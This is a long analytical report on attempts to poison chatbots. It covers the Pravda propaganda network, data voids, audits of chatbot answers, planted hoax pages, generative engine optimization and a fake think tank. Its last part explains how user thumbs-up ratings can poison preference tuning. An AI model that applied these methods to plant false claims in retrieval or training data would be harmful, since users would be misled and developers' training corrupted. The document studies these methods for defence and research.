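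An entrepreneur in Serbia has more than 2,000 of these sites, including the former site of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily, according to WIRED reporting summarised in the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. The former website of Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm that collapsed in 2018, now publishes AI-written articles about privacy. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, found extensive plagiarism there and at least one writer who doesn't exist.

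Where reporters have identified a motive for buying expired domains, it is traffic. WIRED's article on the women's website The Hairpin, quoted in *How Beloved Indie Blog 'The Hairpin' Turned Into an AI Clickbait Farm*, describes the site's new content as "designed to attract search engine traffic". That motive is enough to explain why someone would buy a domain that other sites still link to, even if the buyer has no interest in what models learn.

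Some of this text may well have entered training corpora, since a crawler that has already recorded a domain can return to it after a sale. The reporting on these sites covers their owners, content and traffic, but it doesn't show that anyone published the text to influence a model, or that it changed any model.

A change of owner is a poor warning sign by itself because people buy so many expired domains every day. A site's content can also change without its domain expiring. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company that buys legitimate news sites and turns them into AI content farms. Its owners claim the sites get 50 million page views a month. A search for lapsed registrations could miss them.

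## The Pravda network and the questions it is placed to answer

The Pravda network publishes millions of articles a year and gets almost no traffic, so several research groups have concluded that its articles are intended for software rather than people. It has become the standard example of an attempt to poison chatbots' training data, although nearly all the published evidence concerns chatbots that search the web while answering.

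### Millions of articles, few readers

The network has about 150 websites, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). They publish only material copied from Russian state media, government agencies and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and identified its administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network is separate from the website Pravda.ru.

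About 70 of the sites target European countries, in languages that include English, French, Czech, Irish and Finnish. About 40 more are in Russian and target particular Ukrainian cities and regions, and about 30 cover countries elsewhere, from Burkina Faso to Japan. The rest have themes such as NATO or Donald Trump. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.6 million a year. It thought the true number was higher, because its sample left out some of the busiest sites.

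Very few people read the Pravda sites. NewsGuard cites traffic estimates of 955 visitors a month for one English-language site and 1,006 for the NATO site, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels average 43 followers each. Resilience Media describes the sites as clunky, mistranslated and hard to navigate.

The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch in February 2025 that the network was probably aimed at language models. A statement by John Mark Dougan, an American who makes pro-Kremlin propaganda in Moscow, was also suggestive. He told a round table there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

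Governments pay for this kind of work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that published more than half a million words in nine days under the name of a fake American think tank. The Israeli government had paid the advertising firm behind it nearly a million dollars through subcontracts, and The Guardian called the project an effort to prime chatbots.

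The case is more indirect for the Pravda network. NewsGuard doesn't describe Dougan as one of the network's operators. A site that nobody reads may be written for machines, or it may just be bad propaganda. The network also began seven months before ChatGPT's release, so if chatbots are its target now, they probably weren't at first. Viginum found that the network's operators deliberately work to rank well in search engines, but a page that ranks well can reach people as easily as chatbots.

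### Deliberate seeding and data voids

The American Sunlight Project called the suspected tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming". In the strict sense, the term means flooding the web with text so that developers include it in training data and later models are more likely to repeat its claims.

Others use "grooming" more loosely. NewsGuard wrote that the network was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, which describes live search, but in the same article it explained grooming as the saturation of training data. Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile, reported NewsGuard's results under a headline about flooded training data, although the results were about what chatbots look up.

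The rival explanation is the data void, which can occur without anyone planning it. If no reliable outlet has reported or debunked a claim, a chatbot that searches for it finds only the sites that made it. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applied it to chatbots.

These explanations are compatible, because a data void explains why a chatbot retrieved a page, while deliberate seeding may explain why the page was there. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes both as causes of chatbot errors about Russian propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a good reason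 to think the operators aren't studying chatbots and picking out questions. But a network that translates almost everything into dozens of languages will fill many voids without predicting any particular question.

### The 33% figure and its critics

In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts about each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from an imagined user who wanted to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

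Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. The test is now nearly two years old and is weak evidence about current chatbots, but people still quote the 33% figure.

The 33.55% amounts to 151 false answers, which did not necessarily all come from Pravda. Only 56 answers linked to one of the network's articles, so at least 95 of the false ones contained no such link. Some of these may have come from the two chatbots that never cite sources. Others may have drawn on the outlets that Pravda copies, and NewsGuard warns that blocking the network would leave the original sources in place.

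Alyukov and colleagues published their study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025. On 22 April that year, they had put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They took five from NewsGuard's report, wrote three about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and based five on very specific stories found only on Pravda sites. They asked in English, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and requested a yes or no with an explanation and sources.

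Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other answers that linked to the network warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but about a third treated Pravda as one source among conflicting reports.

The averages hide large differences between chatbots. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini never linked to the network, Grok-2 did so six times, and the remaining links were in 28 of Copilot's 104 answers, or 27%. Yet Gemini gave the most false answers, 14 of the 21 going by the percentages in the paper. The study can't show where Gemini's errors came from.

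None of the 34 links appeared in answers to the questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, but it appeared only where better sources were missing.

This is fair evidence that data voids affect retrieval, though it rests on three well-covered questions. It is much weaker evidence against grooming in the strict sense. A model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without linking to the page it came from. Training might also have its strongest effect on obscure subjects, where little other text contradicts the planted claim, so the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found would be unsurprising under either explanation.

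They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safeguards, and for lumping together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly right. NewsGuard counted refutations separately, but it counted answers that repeated a claim "only with a caveat urging caution" as misinformation.

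### Three audits from 2026

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a test of five models that produced 3,000 answers. The test concerned a different operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the European Union has sanctioned. *AI Manipulation*, a web page by Miller, a co-author of the study, gives the main result as 16.6%. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, this is the share of answers that supported or amplified the foundation's claims. Another 31% used the claims without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

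flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post about the study, objects that Demos asked leading questions about invented stories, and that it had no proof that Russia built the websites to influence models. The second objection is about motive, and the answers are a problem whatever the motive was. The first one matters more for anyone who wants to know how often ordinary users get such answers. Miller, for his part, is clear that the study concerns retrieval and says that the technique works "without touching the model at all".

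The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index in October 2026. Its researchers looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover, then wrote questions about them. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of another 128.

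Many of those answers also cast doubt on the claim. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Claude's answer attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, named the state media that had carried it, and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts this answer as repeating the claim. Mistral answered the question eight times, and its answers ranged from stating flatly that Russia had taken the village to finding no evidence that it had.

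Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%. Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. Across all 128 answers, Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%. These figures better measure how often the models misled people, and they are less than half the headline figures.

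The largest audit is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published in November. It collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews to questions related to the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

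The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. In a comparison using the 2026 Swedish election, 20.9% of the Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources.

### Why the figures run from 5% to 71%

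| Study | Questions | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked neutrally, leadingly and maliciously | Repeating the claim, even with a mild caveat | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| The same | The same | Linking to the Pravda network | 8% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims made by one sanctioned foundation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | 16.6% |
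| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even to rebut it | 70% and 71% |
| The same | The same | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% and 34% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | A national election | Citing any hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

The studies tested different models, asked different things and counted different outcomes, so the rise from 5% to 71% doesn't show that chatbots got worse. GDI counts Claude's answer about Volnoye as a repetition. The same answer probably wouldn't count as support under Alyukov and colleagues' rule, because it doesn't confirm the claim. In the Riga study, the answer would count if it cited the state media, regardless of what it told the reader about them.

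The choice of topics may matter even more. GDI looked only at data voids, so its figures can't show how often people run into one. NewsGuard drew its questions from a catalogue of claims its analysts had already identified as false, and a third of its prompts imitated a malicious user. Slanted questions seem to raise the numbers in other tests too. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers from four chatbots, and more often when the question was biased.

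None of these audits used a random sample of the questions people ask chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would let researchers weight the results. Until then, the audits show how chatbots answer certain difficult questions, but not how many users get a false answer.

### A language problem as well as a data void

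The Riga study also complicates the data-void explanation, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a chatbot had plenty of alternatives. The language of the question made a large difference, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute mainly to how the assistants retrieve and choose sources. A question in Russian tends to bring up pages in Russian, and Russian state outlets publish many of those. The Swedish result suggests that the problem isn't confined to Latvia, although Latvia's Russian-language media made it worse there.

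The two studies counted different sources, so this is consistent with the finding that Pravda turns up mainly on obscure subjects. A little-known aggregator may appear in answers only where there is a data void, while a large state news agency can appear in answers about almost anything. If so, a chatbot that never retrieved a Pravda page would still have most of the problem that the Riga team measured.

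*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found that a blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the search results that supported Russian propaganda narratives, partly because mainstream sites also carried those narratives. When GDI removed 191 sites from Claude's search results, the answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before, though the test covered only 34 pairs of answers.

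Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in hostile citations as the election approached, and they take this as a sign that coordinated interference wasn't the main cause. The finding is evidence against a campaign timed for the vote, but a network that publishes thousands of articles a day all year would also produce a steady rate of citations. Pravda's 1% share of the citations is stronger evidence against it being a major cause.

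### What a citation can prove

A chatbot that links to a page has normally just retrieved it, and the dates confirm this in two of NewsGuard's examples. Several chatbots repeated a false story that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, citing Pravda articles from February 2025. NewsGuard published its results on 6 March, sooner than even the fastest developers could have got new text into a released model. GDI's question about Volnoye concerned a claim from the summer of 2026, and Claude's answer described the reports it had found.

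A false answer without a link may have come from training, but it could also have come from an uncited search or a guess. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used.

NewsGuard's test included two chatbots that cite no sources. If those chatbots also did no searching, their results might have been informative, but NewsGuard did not publish figures for individual chatbots.

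The *Columbia Journalism Review* column states that information a chatbot takes in from the web becomes part of the model's training data. This can happen only if a developer collects the page for training and keeps it after filtering.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Crawlers have already collected some of the network's pages. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl for articles from the network's main English-language site. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

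This is a huge increase from a tiny base. One Common Crawl release contains roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would make up about one page in 50,000. The crawler was also capturing a shrinking share of the site, which was growing much faster than the archived part of it.

An overall share can be misleading, since the network may supply much of the text about an obscure claim. DFRLab thinks the imbalance will be worse in languages with less training text. But it counted only the English site, so the number of archived pages in the network's other languages is unknown.

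The evidence on Pravda doesn't yet support DFRLab's statements that "LLM training data has already been compromised" and that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future answers. DFRLab acknowledges that developers filter Common Crawl, so a page in the archive may never reach a training corpus. Removing near copies should eliminate an especially large share of a network of copied articles, though translated articles could survive because they share no wording with the original.

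At least one developer, the Latvian company Tilde, has removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model for 34 European languages. Before training, Tilde removed the network's domains along with other sites under European sanctions. It still found pro-Russian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it also removed whole groups of documents on subjects including geopolitics, war and history, which made up about 5% of its Russian documents. Tilde doesn't report how many Pravda pages it found, so its work doesn't show how much of the network's content gets into an unfiltered corpus.

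Pravda claims can also reach training data less directly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. An editor who relies on a Pravda article may repeat its claims in Wikipedia's own text, and so add them to later training corpora. The link count doesn't show how many of the surrounding sentences were false or whether any model learned from them.

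### Tests with search switched off

DFRLab also ran a test that involved no searching, using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it could write the rest.

The model completed, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also completed a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster. These results are strong evidence that Meta's training data included the text, whether from the original pages or from copies elsewhere.

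DFRLab's results don't show that the model would repeat the claims to someone who asked. DFRLab reports only how the model continued an article from its first sentence, which is a different task from answering a question about laboratories in Ukraine. Meta's later training might also have taught the assistant version to reject the claim.

The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab rightly concludes that being in the archive doesn't guarantee a place in the training data. But a failed completion is weak evidence that a page was left out, because a model can evidently learn from a page without being able to reproduce it. Bergmanis and colleagues gave their own model the first half of each of 965 documents from its training data. Only 51 of its continuations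 overlapped substantially with the originals, and 36 of those were computer code or translations.

DFRLab couldn't run the test on the Pravda network. Llama's training data stops in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles, and few models of that size are available without the later training. So Pravda pages in the raw archive have been counted, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether any model learned from them.

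Researchers could test whether a newer model learned the network's false claims in training by asking it, with search switched off, about claims the network published well before the model's cut-off. They would also need to ask about similar false claims that nobody had published, because a model may confirm anything that sounds plausible. They could then run the same test on an older model, trained before the network made its claims. If the newer model confirmed the network's claims more often than the unpublished ones, and the older model didn't, the newer model had probably learned them from its training text.

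Even that result wouldn't identify Pravda as the source, since RT or a Telegram channel may have made the same claim first. Researchers could look for something peculiar to the network, such as its mistranslations. Training small models with and without the network's pages would be more conclusive.

An easier first step would be to count Pravda pages in a finished corpus that a developer has published. The Olmo 3 corpus is public, but its web text stops at the end of 2024, when Common Crawl had only just begun to collect many pages from the English site. A count in a corpus built from snapshots taken in late 2025 or later would show how many of the 40,000 articles got through the filters.

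## Single web pages written for an expected question

The Pravda network publishes thousands of articles a day, but a single page can be enough to influence chatbots' answers when hardly anyone else has written about the subject. A BBC journalist and a Swedish medical researcher each tested this by making something up and checking whether chatbots repeated it.

### An imaginary hot-dog contest

In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. The rest of the list mixed invented people with real reporters who had agreed to appear.

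An article falsely claiming that its author was a hot dog eating champion took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

A day is too short for training, so these systems must have retrieved the claim. They also had almost nothing else to retrieve. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's graph of searches for the topic is a flat line.

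That is also the main limit of the test, because a false answer misleads people only if they ask the question. The more worrying questions are those that have few sources now but that many people will ask later, such as questions about a new product or a local business. In the Scientific American podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes finding chatbots that relied on a company's fake study of a medical product and on sponsored articles about personal finance. He also mentions a study, without naming it, in which ChatGPT cited "best of" lists by companies that ranked themselves first in about 44% of cases. It is hard to say what that figure means without knowing how the study chose its questions.

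Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it, but they hadn't fixed it by the time of the interview. The host searched Google for the best hula-hooping traffic police, and the AI Overview described officers whom Germain had invented for a second article.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to copy the trick with an article claiming she had won a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because more pages repeated his claim by then, including the BBC's own article, which explained that the ranking was false. If so, exposing the claim helped it persist. But this is a guess about one failed attempt, and Germain couldn't remember whether it involved Google or ChatGPT.

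### An imaginary disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg wanted to show students how text on the web ends up in a language model's answers. In early 2024 her team invented bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it.

Anyone who read the preprints would have noticed that they were fake. One paper states that it is made up. The lead author's name means "lying loser", the university doesn't exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

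By April 2024, three chatbots were treating the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare", Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others were responses to questions about eyelid colour and blue light.

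Chatbots needed more prompting to give the false diagnosis when a user described only symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The planted pages dominated answers about the made-up word, but answers about sore eyes also drew on ordinary medical information.

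### Did any model learn the disease?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around model training. She knew that developers use Common Crawl, expected some kind of filter to stop the preprints, and was surprised when chatbots repeated them. But the early answers are poor evidence about training-data filters. The first blog post dates from mid-March 2024 and the first preprint from 26 April, so the April answers came at most about six weeks after the first post appeared. Live search is a much more likely explanation than a newly trained model.

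Some answers may not have depended on the planted pages. A chatbot asked about an unfamiliar disease may answer as if the disease were real, and Copilot's reply, as quoted, contains nothing specific to the hoax. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that it had found the pages, unless the question had already mentioned blue light.

Chatbots were still suggesting the disease in 2025, and by then a model could have learned about it in training. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine reports whether search was on, so it's unclear whether the 2025 answers came from training or from a web search.

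A test with search switched off would be easier to interpret here than for the Pravda network, because nobody had used the word "bixonimania" before the experiment. If a model produced the word in reply to a list of symptoms, it would almost certainly have come from text derived from the hoax. The test would need a model whose training data ended after the spring of 2024 but before the spring of 2026, when news coverage put the word on many more pages. No one appears to have published such a test.

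The disease got into the medical literature. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra), which described 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence of the discussion presents bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cites a source for it. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026.

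Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made language models more confident that the disease was real. This is plausible, since search systems could now find a journal article as well as two odd preprints, but she doesn't describe comparing answers from before and after it. The citation does show that a false claim can acquire a more respectable source than its original one. A filter that accepted journals and rejected preprints would have let the citing sentence through.

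The preprint server has since removed both papers. After *Nature* covered the hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began giving corrected answers. The quick correction is consistent with the chatbots retrieving pages, because a search now brings up articles about the hoax. But the developers may also have intervened, so the correction doesn't prove that no model had learned the word.

### What "40% more visibility" means

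Getting pages into chatbots' answers has become a trade, usually called generative engine optimization, or GEO. The name comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023). Marketers still often cite the paper's headline result, that rewriting a page can raise its visibility by up to 40%.

The team built a benchmark of 10,000 questions, each with the text of the top five Google results. They gave those five pages to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations. Then they rewrote one of the pages in nine different ways and measured whether it took up more of the answer. Their main measure gives more weight to sentences near the top:

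visibility of a page = Σ (words in each sentence citing it × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

The team then scaled the scores so that the five pages' shares added up to 100%. An unaltered page had an average share of 19.3%, close to the 20% that an equal split would give. The most effective rewrite raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%.

The 40% is an increase in the page's share of an answer for which it was already certain to be considered. It doesn't mean the page was 40% more likely to be found, and the study didn't measure visits to the page. A larger share for one page also leaves less for the others. When the team applied one method to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page's share rose 115% and the top page's fell 30%.

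Aggarwal and colleagues also tried their methods on Perplexity, a commercial search chatbot, and reported gains of up to 37%. Martinez (2026) notes in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that this test had only 200 examples and that the team uploaded the pages as files. The test therefore did not measure whether Perplexity would have found the pages on the web.

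### What later studies found

Martinez separates the steps that the founding study had combined:

P(page cited) = P(chatbot searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given that it was retrieved)

Aggarwal and colleagues in effect set the first two terms to 1, but in practice both can be small. In one audit that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs, so even a page that it retrieved and cited every time it searched would have appeared in only 42.2% of answers. That audit covered a narrow set of Swiss questions, and the rate will differ elsewhere.

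Rewriting a page so that a chatbot will use it in an answer can make the page less likely to turn up in the chatbot's search. In one of the few experiments to include the search stage, which used 171,003 documents, rewriting only the main text made a page about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited. Another benchmark tested 54 combinations of method and subject area and found a significant gain in three, none of them in question answering. Martinez concludes that no technique in the 45 studies has a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether chatbots find a page.

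Evidence that the trade brings in customers is even weaker. On one website that Martinez discusses, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after some pages were optimized, but visits to the unchanged pages rose 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT.

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that the pages ChatGPT considers vary substantially between repeated runs, and that it doesn't cite everything it retrieves. A screenshot of one answer is therefore a poor guide to what other users see, though it is often all that a marketer or journalist offers.

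These studies are consistent with Germain's result because they mostly concern pages that compete with others on the same subject, whereas Germain's had no rivals. They also help to explain it. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports earlier work in which a page's relevance to the question predicted the order of citations much better than the page's general score did. In another experiment that Martinez reviews, models given conflicting pages favoured those that addressed the question directly, often giving this more weight than signs of credibility that people look for. Germain's page was false, but it was directly relevant to questions about the invented contest it described.

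The wording of the question matters for the same reason. In a study of 112 start-ups, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the question named them, but suggested them in only 3.32% of answers to general questions about what to use. Bixonimania followed the same pattern.

### Accurate pages and false ones

Generative engine optimization (GEO) includes both a hospital rewriting an accurate page so that chatbots can find it and a company inventing a clinical trial. Martinez proposes four tests to tell them apart. The facts and their qualifications must remain true, the evidence must be real and checkable, the page must not contain hidden instructions to the model, and it must disclose any commercial interest and treat competitors fairly.

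The founding study would have trouble passing the second test. Some of its methods had a language model add material to pages, and Martinez points out that the experiment did little to ensure the additions were true. One example in the paper adds an unsourced claim that the use of robots rose 70%.

The disease hoax preprint included a notice that it was made up, but the chatbots passed on the diagnosis without the warning. Many chatbot users never open the source page, so a notice there doesn't protect them.

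### A think tank with no named staff

The best-documented paid campaign used the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, the fake American think tank mentioned earlier in connection with Pravda. The institute's site had 124 reports, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026).

American law requires agents of foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file what they distribute, so some of the reports are now public records. They include the Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* and *What Is Zionism?* (both 2026). According to SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, nearly all the titles are questions that someone might ask a chatbot.

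The Israeli government paid Piro, the firm that built the site, through the advertising group Havas, according to the magazine Responsible Statecraft. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found a $100,000 invoice for two months of work. The filing states that the goal was to educate the American public about Israel. But Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* notes that Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization" and that the site included a file intended to help language models read it. The service and the file are much stronger evidence of intent than anyone has for the Pravda network.

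Hanover is harder to classify than an invented disease. Its reports cite the World Bank, United Nations bodies and Amnesty International, and the one on war crimes opens with the statement that no court has reached a verdict. Such a statement can be accurate and still be part of a one-sided case. The site failed more clearly on disclosure, because it named no staff or authors and, SecurityLab reports, added a section on its funding only after the first press coverage. According to that section, the sponsor doesn't choose topics or approve conclusions.

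The campaign doesn't seem to have achieved much. SecurityLab describes a check in which ChatGPT, with search on, found several of the reports but also warned about the dispute over who was behind them, because it could also retrieve coverage of the site. Wullman reported in Hebrew for ynet, an Israeli news site, that even officials conceded the results were unimpressive for the millions spent.

There is no evidence that Hanover's reports have entered any model's training data, but pages from a related campaign have at least been crawled, which is the stage before that. Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, built ten websites under a contract whose stated tasks included influencing GPT's answers. SecurityLab reports that Common Crawl captured pages from these sites 912 times between January and June 2026, but doesn't say who counted the captures.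 Some may be repeats of the same page. Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini also cited the sites in separate tests.

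## User ratings of a model's own answers

The rating buttons under a chatbot's answers give an attacker a way to influence the model's training without planting a web page, which a crawler might not collect or filtering might remove.

In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that an outsider could use thumbs-up ratings to poison the later stages of training, which mostly use private data. They ran no experiment, but other researchers have tested the idea on a small model.

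### How ratings change a model

In preference tuning, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the next version to favour the kind of answer those people rated highly. Many developers first train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score higher. Developers can also train the chatbot directly on the rated answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

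For each rated answer, KTO tries to minimise this loss:

loss = 1 − σ(*f* × β × (log(*p*/*p*₀) − *z*))

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, *p* is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and *p*₀ is the original model's probability. *z* measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have moved overall. β and σ mean the same as in the formula for adaptive unlearning. The loss for a well-rated answer falls as the model becomes more likely to give it.

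Developers had some reason to think training on user ratings was safe. One user's ratings should have little effect among everyone else's, and earlier research suggested that preference tuning changes a model's tone and style more than its knowledge. Users also can't write the training text, because they can only rate what the model has written.

### Rating up an answer that the model gives only sometimes

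*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a user can poison a model by rating only the model's own answers. The user gets the model to give a false answer some of the time and a harmless one otherwise, then rates the false one up. The user thus in effect chooses the content of an answer written entirely by the model. After training on enough of these ratings, the model was also more likely to prefer the false answer when asked about the subject in an ordinary way.

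Earlier attacks needed more access. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who could insert whole pairs of answers into a preference dataset. Adding pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data was enough to make a model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably.

A thumbs-up changes the model more when it rewards an answer the model gives only sometimes, because training can't do much to raise a probability that is already close to 1. If the user orders the model to repeat a false sentence, the model will do so almost every time, so rewarding it changes almost nothing. If the model gives the false answer half the time, training can nearly double its probability, and the change can carry over to other questions on the same subject. The probability of a very rare answer has even more room to rise, but the user would hardly ever get to rate it.

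### What the experiments found

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their main experiment used KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and represented honest users' ratings.

The team first tested how well the method could work if the attacker had full control of the poisoned examples. They wrote false answers about two imaginary animals and inserted them directly into the training data with positive ratings. The model then preferred the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave poisoned answers to 93% of open questions. This shows that preference tuning can teach a model new "facts", but an ordinary user could not insert answers directly into the training data.

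The attack was much weaker with only prompts and ratings. The model originally preferred the false statement on 5% of multiple-choice questions, and two versions of the attack raised this to 51% and 65%. On open questions, at most 16% of answers were poisoned.

Each multiple-choice question offered two statements, and the team recorded which one the model assigned the higher probability. A score of 51% therefore means that a model which had strongly favoured the harmless statement now favoured neither overall, not that it would tell half its users about the imaginary animal. The attack lost most of its effect on the open questions, which are closer to what a user would experience.

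GPT-4o scored the open answers, with 70% of the weight on explicit repetition of the planted claims and 30% on subtler influence. An answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4 out of 1, so subtle influence alone was not enough.

The multiple-choice and open-question tests also used separately trained models. For the open questions, the team made smaller adjustments at each training step and went through the data three times instead of once, partly "to prevent model collapse". This suggests that some of the models behind the multiple-choice results might not have been able to write usable text. Those models still scored around 60% on a short general-knowledge test, but that test is also multiple choice, so it might not reveal whether they could write.

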